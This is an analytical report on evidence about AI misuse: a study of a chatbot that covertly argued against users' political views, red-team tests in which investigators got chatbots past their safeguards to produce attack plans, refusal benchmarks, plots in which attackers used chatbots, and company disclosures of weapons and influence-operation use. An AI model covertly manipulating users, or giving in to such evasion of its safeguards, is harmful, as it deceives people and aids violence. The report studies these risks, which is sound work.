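People in nearly all these experiments agreed to a conversation about politics. A company or government that controlled a popular assistant could instead slip arguments into its everyday answers. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested this by randomly dividing 3,160 people into three groups. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used the ordinary chatbot and then had a single conversation in which the AI openly tried to persuade them.

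Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy, while the single open conversation moved them by 21. The researchers also measured the effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's opinions vary. The covert effect was also small by that measure, at 0.034, and the open conversation's effect was 0.36, about ten times as large instead of 21 times.

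The covert chatbot could argue only when a user brought up the subject, which may not have happened often. An open conversation stays on the subject throughout, but people can decline to have one. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments therefore probably overstate the danger to democracy.

That seems right for an outside campaign that has to attract people to its chatbot. It is less reassuring when the persuader runs an assistant that much of the population already uses, because a small effect on each person can add up. The experiment also covered only one policy over eight weeks, while people may use the same assistant for years.

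### From one conversation to an electorate

To change an election, a message has to reach people and they have to accept it. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) included both steps in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* when they compared the cost of chatbots with that of ordinary campaigning. According to Simon, they estimated that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a language model and $100 by traditional methods. With $1 million, a campaign could persuade about 13,000 to 21,000 people instead of 10,000. This saving is useful but much smaller than the fall in the cost of writing the messages, because the campaign still has to pay to reach people.

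The effect on an electorate is roughly the share of voters who have the conversation, multiplied by the share of those it wins over and the share who stay persuaded until they vote. In an invented example, a campaign invites all 10 million voters in a country to talk to its chatbot. Four per cent begin a conversation and half of those stay long enough for it to matter, which leaves 200,000 people. The chatbot wins over 5 per cent, or 10,000 people, and a third of those are still persuaded on election day. The campaign has gained about 3,300 supporters, or 0.03 per cent of the electorate.

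The other rows of the table change one or more of these invented assumptions. The last row uses the 1-point effect that Velez and colleagues measured, and assumes the assistant keeps arguing until election day, so the effect doesn't fade.

| Situation | People reached | Won over at first | Still persuaded on election day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign chatbot reaches 2% of voters | 200,000 | 10,000 | 3,300 |
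| The same chatbot, but twice as persuasive | 200,000 | 20,000 | 6,700 |
| The original chatbot reaches every voter | 10,000,000 | 500,000 | 167,000 |
| Half of voters use an assistant that argues covertly | 5,000,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |

Doubling the chatbot's persuasiveness adds about 3,300 supporters, while reaching everyone adds more than 160,000. The covert assistant is a fifth as persuasive as the original chatbot but gains 15 times as many supporters. The actual number could be lower, because Velez and colleagues measured opinions about a policy, and people may be slower to change their vote.

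The share of people willing to have these conversations is therefore crucial, but experiments provide little evidence about it. Participants in the 2026 study earned about £12 an hour, and their political conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) point out in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* that most research enforces exposure to the AI and ignores whether people regard such outreach as legitimate. A voter who resents being approached by a political chatbot can close the window. Simon likewise thinks getting people's attention is harder than making the AI persuasive.

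Payment does not explain the whole result, however. In the 2025 study, people could leave after two exchanges and still receive their full fee, but they stayed for an average of seven. They seem to have found the discussion interesting once it had begun. In the 2026 follow-up, some of the effect was still there months later, so participants were probably not just giving the answers they thought researchers wanted. These are good reasons to believe that the conversations changed minds, but the participants had already chosen to take part in a survey.

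Real voters also hear from the other side. In the invented example, an equally persuasive rival chatbot that reaches 150,000 people would win about 2,500 supporters who stay persuaded until election day, cutting the first campaign's net gain from 3,300 to about 800. Lin's study found that chatbots could move people towards either Harris or Trump, so both campaigns can use the technique. This competition and limited reach may help explain why Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, found no evidence of comparable effects outside experiments.

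Rival campaigns cancel each other out only if they have similar models and similar access to voters. One side could gain a lasting advantage by having a better model or a larger audience. Even when both sides can use the best models, the companies that supply them can decide which positions their models can be used to argue for. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that influence could then pass from the campaigns to those companies.

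## Explosives and attack planning: tests of chatbots and records of real plots

Researchers have run controlled trials of AI in laboratory biology and in persuasion, but no published trial seems to have compared people who use AI to plan an attack with people who use only the internet. The public evidence comes from outsiders who asked chatbots for help and recorded the answers, and from police who found chatbot records while investigating real plots.

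### A covert test for Congress

On 18 November 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, released the results of a covert test. Senator Maggie Hassan had asked GAO to look into malicious uses of AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes two scenarios that its staff chose after talking to experts: a homemade bomb meant to cause mass casualties, and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. The staff selected ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok because they were the most used chatbots in April 2026, and randomly assigned two to each scenario. Meyer's *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks* (2026) reports that the investigators posed as ordinary users.

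Each chatbot produced an attack plan in less than 12 hours. The plans named specific places and methods, and the two bombing plans also gave an exact date and time. In every test, safeguards refused a request, removed information or suspended the account at some point, but the investigators got round them with techniques that were already common. Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026) reports that one platform locked the investigators' account only after its chatbot had provided the information. Another platform erased part of a conversation, possibly by mistake.

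GAO checked whether the plans would work by doing further research, visiting sites and interviewing experts, who also advised on which parts it could check safely. The experts included a bomb squad commander from a large city's fire department, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). The checks found some mistakes. *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026) reports that one plan put roads in the wrong place and another missed an obstacle that was obvious on the ground.

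GAO had some reason to call the plans viable despite the two mistakes, because an attacker who visited the site would notice either one. But "viable" here means that informed people examined a plan and thought it could succeed. Site visits and interviews cannot show whether an inexperienced person could build a working device from the instructions.

### How much four attempts can prove

ABC News notes that GAO ran its test only once with each chatbot. One run could include many requests over several hours, so it was more like an attempt by a determined attacker than by a casual one. If such an attacker succeeded only half the time, four successes in four runs would happen one time in 16. The test shows that all four chatbots could produce such a plan in spring 2026, but one run per chatbot is too few to give a reliable success rate for any of them.

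GAO did not publish its methods or say which chatbot produced which plan, because that would help attackers. This was sensible, but it means outsiders cannot repeat the test. Anthropic replied that it could not verify the findings, although it accepted that someone persistent enough can extract dangerous material from a chatbot. Google said that GAO had tested earlier models. All four companies said they had improved their models or safeguards since the test. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, pointed out that the investigators had used a paid American account, which it considers lower-risk and moderates differently. The result may therefore be less typical of Grok's users as a whole, but an attacker could also pay for an account.

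The companies' most important objection, which Raw Story also reports, is that the test had no control group using a search engine. GAO accepts that the information was not new, but claims that the chatbots turned it into viable plans "within hours, rather than weeks or months". The time saved is an estimate, because no second team did the same job by ordinary means. GAO also says the time could vary with the user's experience. Its investigators had experts to consult, and a novice might take longer to get the answers and be worse at recognising the useful ones.

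### Asking 27 models for help

Tech Against Terrorism, a London non-profit that helps technology companies deal with terrorist content, tested far more models but each in less depth. Its *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026) presents a benchmark of 27 models and almost 2,500 requests based on real terrorist uses, each a single question with no follow-up. The models refused outright 57 per cent of the time. In another 15 per cent of responses, they began by refusing and then supplied the content anyway.

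Around a third of responses (32 per cent, according to the German broadcaster DW) gave what the testers considered usable help beyond what a web search would easily find. In total, 43 per cent of responses were not full refusals, so about a quarter of these contained nothing the testers thought an attacker could use.

The average includes two open-weight models whose safety training somebody had removed, and which complied with 89 and 100 per cent of requests. If every model received the same number of requests, and those two gave a usable answer whenever they complied, the other 25 models gave usable help about 27 per cent of the time. The altered models therefore raise the average somewhat but do not account for most of it. The bigger concern is that people can run them on their own computers, where no company can monitor what they ask.

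The models refused about 80 per cent of requests about explosives, but a far smaller share on some other subjects. Developers seem to have trained their models most thoroughly on widely recognised dangers. Rewording otherwise identical requests raised compliance from 17 to 42 per cent.

An 80 per cent refusal rate is compatible with GAO's success against every chatbot it tried, because its investigators could keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 20 per cent chance of getting through, ten attempts would give an 89 per cent chance of at least one success. The actual figure would be lower, because a model that refuses one request will often refuse a similar one. GAO obtained a plan even from Claude, which was among the safest models in Tech Against Terrorism's ranking.

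Tech Against Terrorism calls its results a conservative minimum because it asked only in English, asked no follow-up questions and covered 26 of the 151 uses it had identified. That is a reasonable description of how often the models can be induced to answer, but not necessarily of how much harm the answers would cause. In October the organisation released further results, in which three in five models failed its safety test, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* (2026). The failure rate depends on where the testers set the pass mark, so this result does not show a rise from one third to three fifths.

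An earlier test by CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, also found that chatbots often helped. According to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*, the researchers posed as 13-year-old boys in late 2025 and tried ten popular chatbots in 18 scenarios, including bombings and shootings. Eight of the ten helped in more than half of their responses, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Only Claude consistently tried to talk the user out of violence, doing so in 76 per cent of responses. This might affect someone in distress more than a bare refusal would, but the study could not measure that because it had no real users.

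### Willing answers can be wrong or redundant

These tests mainly measure whether a model will answer. An answer makes an attacker more capable only if it is accurate enough to use, is better than what they could have found without AI, and describes something they are able to carry out.

Tech Against Terrorism says that "A refusal rate is not a safety rating." Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 dangerous requests. Thirty of the answers are correct, but a search engine would quickly have provided 25 of those, so the model added something useful in only five cases. A second model that answered just five requests would be equally dangerous if all five answers were correct and hard to find elsewhere. Comparing how often the two models comply would make the first look eight times as bad.

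Its benchmark tries to address this problem by measuring whether each response goes beyond what an easy web search would find. This is better than counting refusals, but somebody still has to judge from the text how much the response would help. Such judgements have been wrong in biology. For example, forecasters overestimated how much chatbots would help the novices in Active Site's study.

The biology result may not carry over to explosives. Amateurs have built bombs for generations without AI, while hardly any of Active Site's novices finished the core biology tasks, with or without AI. When more people can already do something, even a small proportional gain can add many successes. AI could therefore improve a bomb-maker's chances only modestly and still contribute to more attacks than it would in biology, though each would usually do far less damage than an epidemic.

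### What investigators found in two bombings

Criminal investigations, unlike tests, can show that a real attacker used a chatbot, but they are much worse at showing whether the chatbot made a difference.

On 1 January 2025 a vehicle exploded outside a hotel in Las Vegas, injuring seven people. The driver, a serving US Army special forces soldier, had shot himself just beforehand. Police said a week later that he had asked ChatGPT about explosives while preparing. The sheriff said it was the first case he knew of in the United States of someone using ChatGPT to help build a device. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had given information already available on the internet and had warned against illegal activity.

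The driver's questions are good evidence that he consulted the chatbot, but they do not establish that its answers changed what he built. Because he died, no court examined the matter. He had many years of military service and could quite likely have managed with a search engine, though he may have found the chatbot quicker.

In May 2025 a 25-year-old man set off a bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four other people. According to an FBI affidavit, records from an AI chat application showed that he had looked for information about explosives. Prosecutors charged a second man with supplying materials for the bomb, but he died in custody the next month, so no court tested the allegations. If the allegations were true, some of the bomber's knowledge could have come from the second man, so even complete chat records would not show how far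 the bomber would have got without AI.

To learn more from such cases, investigators would need to compare the chatbot's answers with what the person did next. If someone was stuck, got a correct answer and then changed the design, that would be fairly strong evidence that the chatbot helped. If the person asked about something they had already done, the chatbot probably made little difference. Police have no particular reason to publish this comparison, since prosecutors need to prove what a defendant did and intended, and rarely that a chatbot was indispensable.

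### A dozen plots, or more than thirty

The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research centre in The Hague, has identified at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the start of 2025. ICCT's *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI* (2026) analyses twelve violent plots in which people used chatbots, focusing on attack preparation rather than propaganda.

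A teenager was arrested in Montreal in late August 2026 on suspicion of planning a school attack. Police allege that the suspect used AI in "the potential planning of an attack". That wording could cover anything from a detailed plan written by a chatbot to a few questions that had no influence on the plot. ABC News reports that authorities have also said gunmen used AI to plan mass shootings in Florida and Canada. Those attacks were carried out, but they are weak evidence about explosives, because a shooting does not require the attacker to build anything.

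Tech Against Terrorism has a longer list, with more than 30 public cases and at least 11 AI tools. It includes mass violence as well as terrorism and extremism, which may explain much of the difference from ICCT's total. The organisation links its cases to more than 70 deaths, counting people who died in events where somebody used AI. Some of the attackers might have killed as many people without a chatbot's help, and others might have given up, so the figure doesn't measure how many people would have lived without AI.

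The European Union recorded 45 terrorist attacks in 2025, according to *EU warns of a chilling new terror menace 25 years after 9/11* (Cook, 2026). About half failed or were foiled, and six people died. Police in 21 member countries arrested 486 people on suspicion of links to terrorism. The eleven plots ICCT counted are spread over nearly two years and two continents, so the known cases with AI seem to be a small share of the total. But the two counts cover different periods and places and may define a plot differently, so they can't be used to calculate a meaningful percentage.

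### Why the known cases are a poor sample

Researchers learn about a plot when the attacker strikes, the police make an arrest or somebody leaves a record. The data will therefore rarely include people who used AI, followed bad advice and gave up, or people who are still planning. The data probably overrepresent careless people, who asked incriminating questions from their own accounts and kept the history on their phones. A more careful plotter might run an open-weight model at home, so no company would have a copy of the conversation.

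Known cases may also be rising partly because police search for chatbot records more often. Ten years ago nobody searched a suspect's phone for them, and now this may be routine.

Even a perfect count of plots involving AI would be hard to interpret, because attackers use the same everyday tools as everyone else. Suppose there are 100 plots every year, and plotters are as likely as other people to use chatbots. If the share of the population using chatbots rises from 10 to 50 per cent, the number of plots involving AI will rise from 10 to 50, even if the chatbots help none of the plotters.

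A rise in the total number of plots, or in the share that succeed, would be better evidence of uplift. So would a change in who succeeds, such as more complex attacks by people with no training and no accomplices. These measures have problems of their own, because attacks also become more or less frequent with political events and the quality of policing. With a few dozen attacks a year across the EU, a modest effect would be very hard to detect. If AI caused five extra attacks in a year when 45 would otherwise be expected, the increase would be smaller than the ordinary variation from one year to the next. (For events that occur independently at an average of 45 a year, that variation is typically about seven in either direction.)

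Reports by AI companies to the police could reveal some plots earlier and produce a less skewed sample. Hassan wants the law to require companies to report illegal activity, according to Raw Story. But the earlier the police step in, the harder it is to know whether the person would have carried out an attack. A count based on such reports would include people who were fantasising or curious, and would depend on how readily each company reported its users.

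### The argument that it was already online

Developers often respond to reports that their chatbot gave dangerous advice by saying the same information was available elsewhere, as OpenAI did after Las Vegas. People made this argument about the internet long before they made it about AI. In 1997 the US Department of Justice told Congress that bomb-making instructions were already easy to find in libraries and bookshops as well as online.

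The argument is strong because blocking a chatbot's answer achieves almost nothing if a person would have found the same information within minutes. Strict blocking also hinders chemistry students, novelists and people who clear mines. The argument also fits the definition of uplift, since a test that ignores other sources will count information as uplift even if attackers have been able to find it for decades.

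Even when information is already online, people may not know what to do with it. Some online instructions are wrong, incomplete or dangerous to the person who follows them, and a novice may be unable to tell these from the good ones. A chatbot can gather material from many places, adapt it to the user's circumstances and explain the parts they do not understand. It can also answer follow-up questions, which a web page cannot. GAO similarly says that the chatbots' contribution was to combine existing information into a plan.

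Speed could also matter if people tend to lose interest or get caught while planning. Suppose an attack takes 30 days of research and 30 days of preparation, and each day there is a 2 per cent chance that someone notices and informs the police. The plotter has a 30 per cent chance of getting through all 60 days unnoticed. If AI cuts the research to one day, that chance rises to 53 per cent, even though everything the plotter learned was already online. This assumes that preparation takes as long as before and that using the chatbot is no riskier than reading web pages. If the company monitors conversations and reports serious threats, a day with the chatbot could be riskier than a month of ordinary research.

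A controlled trial could safely test whether a chatbot explains things well enough to be more useful than a search engine. Researchers could give a chatbot group and a search engine group the same harmless planning task with similar demands to attack planning, such as organising a complicated event from scattered and partly unreliable sources. They would then measure the time taken and the errors left in each plan. This would test GAO's claim about hours and weeks, but not whether anyone can build a device, which GAO did not test either.

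Subrahmanian (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, expects AI to lower the barriers to planning, propaganda and recruitment without suddenly transforming terrorism. He also expects it to strengthen counterterrorism tools. The known plots are consistent with the gradual change he predicts, but the sample is so small and skewed that it is also consistent with several other predictions.

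Groups that have used chatbots for longer still have to turn advice into practice. Former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, told a Cambridge researcher that the group uses AI heavily, though so far only for conventional attacks. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports that one faction used AI to work out how to copy a motorcycle stunt from a film, and that eighteen fighters died in training before eight managed it.

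## What AI companies report about weapons-related use

The company that runs a chatbot can read a suspect's conversations while the activity is still under way, whereas police usually read them after an arrest or an attack. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), released on 10 September, was to the company's knowledge the first time any business had published evidence of possible biological weapons work on its own platform.

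The document is 154 pages long, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*. It covers activity that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, fraud, propaganda and weapons-related use. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable or new, and says they are not typical. They are therefore good evidence of what some people have tried, but not of how common such attempts are.

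### From a flagged message to a banned account

According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the company's investigators get leads from automated detection tools, enforcement staff, intelligence partners and public sources. They work out what a user was doing and, where the evidence allows, who the user is. The company then bans the accounts and uses the findings to improve its safeguards. It sometimes also informs governments, other companies or the public.

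One Anthropic investigation began in May 2026, when a classifier (a separate model that screens for dangerous requests) blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made a virus more harmful. Anthropic looked further because it was worried that the applicants appeared to be civilians but the work was to take place at a military research institute. Its investigators connected the request to an unauthorised service for dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude.

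Anthropic banned the accounts and told government authorities and the other AI companies affected. The service's operator was back within days. The virus research continued, and Claude later helped edit some of the written results. Banned users can still get help elsewhere or find a way to regain access.

### What only the company can see

Company records show what people ask AI models for when pursuing their own plans, sometimes over several weeks, and occasionally what they do with the answers. For example, a weapons team in Yemen returned to Claude within hours of testing a rocket to find out why the test had failed. Volunteers in uplift trials do a task set by researchers, and no ethical experiment could observe a real weapons team working like this. Governments and United Nations panels have usually had to reconstruct weapons programmes from recovered hardware and public sources, long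 after the design work.

The records have no control group, however. Anthropic defines uplift as how much more harm somebody causes with AI than without it, and considers the speed, scale and depth of the work. Its investigators can read what Claude contributed, but they have to guess what the person would have done otherwise. An hour with Claude might have saved a scientist a week of writing, or the scientist might have got the same help from another chatbot in the same time.

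### Five projects and no finding of intent

Three of the five biological cases involved viruses, and two involved toxins or venoms. The users were working scientists who hid that they were in places where Anthropic does not offer its models. At least four of the projects had links to a state or military institution. All five projects could have served harmful purposes as well as legitimate ones, such as developing vaccines or painkillers.

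Anthropic does not assert that any of the scientists meant harm. In *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Volz quotes Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, on the military case: "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised". Klein was still concerned that a military institution was doing this kind of work.

Scientists in a blocked country have to hide their location to use Claude for anything, including cancer research, so hiding it is not in itself a sign of weapons work. Suppose one in 100 research groups in that country secretly works on weapons. If all 100 must hide their location to get access, learning that a group did so leaves the chance that it works on weapons at one in 100. The military institute is better evidence. If weapons projects were ten times as likely as other projects to be based at one, the chance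 would rise to about 9 per cent, enough to justify an investigation but far from proof.

In one of the toxin cases, the researcher told Claude to keep descriptions in official progress reports vague. Rules about access do not explain this instruction, but scientists have ordinary reasons for secrecy, such as protecting unpublished results.

Scientists may not know what their work is for. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, where most of the thousands of researchers thought they were doing basic or defensive research. The company also argues that users who openly say they want to cause harm are probably unsophisticated, since skilled ones would hide it. An innocent-looking request is therefore not very reassuring, but it is not a sign of guilt either, because nearly every honest biologist sends requests that look the same.

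Anthropic concludes that it cannot reliably tell a user's intent from requests in highly technical dual-use fields, the same problem that Bengio's proposed guardrail has. Its answer is also trusted access, supported by checks on users' institutions and enough stored data to detect misuse.

Some of the public reaction treated intent as settled, although Anthropic had left it open. Zimmermann's (2026) article, for example, was headlined *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models misused to develop biological weapons*. Andrew Weber, who oversaw nuclear, chemical and biological defence programmes at the Pentagon under President Obama, read the findings before their release. He told Volz that they were "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models. He argued that Russia, China and North Korea still develop prohibited biological weapons, so American companies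 should deny access to researchers from those countries.

Weber's policy would exclude researchers because of the country they work for, so it does not depend on proving what these particular scientists wanted. But his description of them makes a claim about their intentions that goes beyond what Anthropic found. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who briefly led the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, also read the findings early. She saw them as real-world support for the worry that bad actors are covertly using AI to improve their chances of building dangerous pathogens. The cases are much stronger evidence that people used AI covertly than that those people were bad actors.

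### How much Claude helped

The help ranged from organising documents to what Anthropic calls true research assistance and acceleration. One virus researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Classifiers on the stronger models blocked this kind of work, so all the conversations took place on two of Anthropic's weakest models. The company estimates that the help was mainly clerical, but its description of that help includes coming up with and designing studies, which many scientists would consider a central part of research. Anthropic also thinks the benefit was small because those two models cannot do expert-level biology, which is a more persuasive reason.

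In another case, the much stronger Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis, experimental design and statistics. The classifier did not intervene because the project was explicitly about weakening a virus, though the same knowledge could help somebody strengthen one. The application is only a plan, and it may contain serious errors, as did every plan in Anthropic's trials with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5.

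The toxin and venom projects went ahead largely unblocked. Anthropic had designed its classifier to keep novices away from known weapons capable of mass casualties, but the users were trained scientists working on new molecules. The company eventually banned them for using Claude from an unsupported region.

Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity associated with institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, so at most about 17 had notable dual-use potential, and the real number may be much lower. A project that lasts a year would appear in every monthly search, so multiplying 35 by 12 would not give a yearly total. The search covered only activity that Anthropic had already linked to these institutions.

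None of the biological or conventional-weapons cases involved Anthropic's most capable models, the Fable and Mythos classes. But the general public cannot use the Mythos models, and Anthropic released Fable 5 with stricter limits on biology, so the absence of cases may reflect restricted access more than a lack of interest. Anthropic says it can no longer give the assurance it gave about its 2025 models, which was that they tested well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research.

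### Weapons engineers, buyers and analysts

The six conventional-weapons cases involved three users or groups in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. The users developed or designed weapons systems in four cases and bought goods or gathered intelligence in the other two.

| Who used Claude | Kind of help | How far the work got |
|---|---|---|
| A group in northern Yemen | Guidance software for rockets and missiles | One rocket test, which apparently failed |
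| A person associated with a Chinese defence manufacturer | Specification and proposal for a defence against torpedoes | A proposal of over 200 pages and parts of the software |
| A freelance team in Russia | Software for a swarm of attack drones | Simulations, and code loaded onto real circuit boards |
| A Chinese military-industrial researcher | Software for choosing air-defence targets | Twelve versions, later with targets in Taiwan as the default |
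| A procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau | Finding suppliers and drafting documents to get round trade controls | One order described as shipped, some final customers unknown |
| A Chinese defence-intelligence writer | Research on foreign microwave weapons and their suppliers | Briefings and a 23-page report for leaders |

The people developing weapons already had relevant expertise and access to hardware. Claude mostly took the place of software engineers and technical writers, or criticised a draft as a hostile reviewer would. This is evidence that AI can make a capable group faster and cheaper to run. It is little evidence of whether AI would help an untrained person build a bomb, since none of the six cases involved an untrained person.

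Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the Yemeni group's requests but not all of them. The company has no evidence that the group put a working weapon into service. But by the time Anthropic banned the accounts, the group had built simulation software that runs without Claude, so the ban does not stop the group from using it.

The users' purpose was easier to establish here than in biology, because missile guidance software has few medical uses. But "misuse" in these cases means breaking Anthropic's rules on what its models may do and where people may use them. It can include normal work for a defence company, such as writing a proposal for its own country's navy. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, said in WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* that companies are in an uncomfortable position when they have to make "value judgments at societal scale"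 without democratic oversight.

Anthropic was also more certain about what people did than about who they were. It could not tie the torpedo proposal to a specific organisation. The Russian drone team claimed to have state funding, but Anthropic could not verify this and judged them to be freelancers rather than part of the government. The company did not name the group in Yemen, though Volz writes that the context makes clear it was the Houthi militia.

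### One company judging its own product

Anthropic decided what counted as misuse, estimated how much its product had helped, and assessed its own safeguards. It was also planning to sell shares to the public that autumn, as WDBO notes. Alarming cases suggest that its models are powerful and support its argument for restricting access to them. Successful bans suggest to customers and regulators that the company has the problem under control. A company can exaggerate both the threat and its own response, so the result is not balanced just because these two interests conflict.

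The details that embarrass Anthropic are more credible than its general assurances, because it had little to gain from revealing that a banned operator returned within days or that some requests about missiles got through. Its statement that classifiers "robustly" guard the subjects they cover is harder to assess. If a classifier stopped 95 of 100 dangerous requests and nobody noticed the other five, the company would record 95 successes and no failures.

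The company withheld the names of the scientists, their institutions and their countries, because identifying people who may be innocent could expose them to harm. This is a good reason, but it means outsiders can check very little. The National (2026) quotes an anonymous X user who complained that the media repeat Anthropic's claims without being able to verify them. The post carries no authority, but the complaint is fair. Weber and Monarez reviewed the written findings rather than the conversations behind them.

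The biggest gap in this reporting is the total number of cases. Five cases could be half of all the serious ones on the platform or 1% of them. Anthropic could estimate the total without identifying anyone if it had two independent detection methods. Suppose the first finds 20 worrying projects, the second finds 15, and ten are on both lists. The second method found half of the first method's projects, so it probably finds about half of all worrying projects, which suggests a total of 30. The two lists contain 25 different projects, so both methods would have missed about five. The real total would probably be higher, because people careful enough to avoid one method are likely to avoid the other.

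Publishing the cases may also make future records less complete. Scientists who learn that a company reads their unpublished work and shares findings with governments may switch to a model that nobody monitors, and the most secretive scientists have the strongest reason to do so.

### What OpenAI and Google disclose

By October 2025, OpenAI had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks of malicious users in under two years (*Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, 2025). Their activities included scams, hacking, covert influence operations and state repression. OpenAI found that these users were adding AI to old methods to work faster, not gaining new offensive abilities from its models. The weapons engineers Anthropic described fit this pattern fairly well, since they used Claude to speed up work they already understood.

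OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) explains that misuse is seldom confined to one platform and that some people use different companies' models at different stages. One company may therefore see a series of harmless requests that would look alarming alongside what the same person asked elsewhere. Companies can fill some of these gaps by sharing findings, but not when someone does part of the work on a privately run open-weight model.

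Google has another source of evidence, because its security staff also respond to break-ins at other organisations. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) combined findings from that work with information from Gemini, Google's chatbot. The November edition also covers misuse of other companies' tools. Investigating a break-in can reveal what an attacker did, which chatbot records alone often cannot. For biological weapons, the equivalent evidence would come from inspecting a laboratory or investigating an outbreak.

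Some information about weapons-related requests has come from journalists instead of the companies. *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026) describes a Wall Street Journal investigation whose sources included current and former employees of AI companies. The investigation found that hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons. OpenAI said most of the requests concerned poisons. Specialists who later reviewed the conversations judged some of the answers dangerously accurate, and the instructions were reportedly simple enough for a high-school student.

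These users seem to have been much more like the novices in uplift trials than like Anthropic's working scientists. But accurate answers do not establish uplift, and it is not known how many of the hundreds of users wanted to hurt someone and how many were curious, writing fiction or testing the system.

The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* reports that, according to the same investigation, OpenAI executives told employees the models should not refuse too often, so as not to block health researchers. OpenAI rated GPT-5 high-risk internally in summer 2025 and lowered the rating that autumn, although employees kept finding problematic answers after the model's release. Outsiders would need to see the evidence for lowering the rating to judge whether it was reasonable.

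OpenAI banned the users but did not tell the authorities, and no law required it to. After Anthropic's disclosure, Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, complained to Common Dreams that the country was relying on AI companies to block weapons of mass destruction voluntarily. OpenAI says in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that it may notify the police in the worst cases of biological misuse. Its broader policy, set out in *Our commitment to community safety*, is to notify them when a conversation indicates an "imminent and credible" risk of harm to others.

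That test suits a person who seems about to attack somebody, but not a weapons programme, where the work may take years and the scientists may never mention a target. A much lower threshold would mean reporting many more harmless people. If five of 500 flagged users were dangerous, reporting all 500 would give the police 99 harmless people to investigate for every dangerous one.

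## Influence operations and elections in practice

Outsiders can sometimes check how far an influence operation got because it has to publish something, whereas a weapons project can stay secret for years. AI companies see operators planning and writing, and can then search news sites and social media for the finished text. In September 2026 Anthropic described nine operations that had used Claude, aimed at audiences on six continents. Governments, state media, advertising firms and an exiled opposition movement were behind them.

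### What operators use AI for

Most operators used AI to produce text. Anthropic traced one network of about 70 invented news sites to a French advertising agency, which used Claude to write articles in about 20 languages. The agency often rewrote a real journalist's story with opposite political slants for different countries, under the names of fictitious reporters. An operator in Kenya requested batches of 50 posts meant to look like spontaneous comments from citizens, and used the same method to advertise shops.

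Other operators used Claude to sort audiences, manage fake accounts or do office work. A Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic had it draft a radio station's employment contracts, which required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia. Claude also helped score the journalists' articles and recommended which staff to keep.

The operators usually chose the message themselves. In the Kenyan operation, Anthropic found that they had settled all the main political points before they opened Claude. AI did work that operators would otherwise have had to hire people to do, and the weapons engineers in Anthropic's records used it the same way.

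### The Breakout Scale

Anthropic and OpenAI rate influence operations on the *Breakout Scale*, which measures how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. Ben Nimmo, who now investigates such operations for OpenAI, devised the scale for the Brookings Institution in 2020.

| Category | How far the operation has spread |
|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform |
| 2 | Several platforms but no new communities, or new communities on one platform |
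| 3 | Several platforms, with real users picking it up |
| 4 | Mainstream news media |
| 5 | Celebrities or other prominent people repeat it |
| 6 | It causes a change of policy or other concrete action, or calls for violence |

The scale doesn't measure whether people believed the message. A single placement in a news outlet can also raise the rating a lot. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a campaign defending an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina. Its Facebook posts typically drew fewer than ten reactions, but OpenAI rated the campaign at the low end of category four because regional news sites had published some of its articles.

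Anthropic's ratings of five of its cases, and the evidence for a sixth that it did not rate, show how weakly output and audience are related:

| Operation | Known output | Evidence of an audience | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| French agency's news sites | At least 8,913 articles | Little engagement | 2 |
| Platform aimed at Malaysian voters | About 1,000 fake accounts and a fake news site | No spread to real communities | 2 |
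| Iranian state-aligned propaganda | Plans and posts in six languages | Sympathetic channels shared it | 3 |
| Fabricated news in Bangladesh | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories | Matching videos on several channels | 3 |
| Radio in the Central African Republic | Daily scripts and posts | FM broadcasts and local news outlets | 4 |
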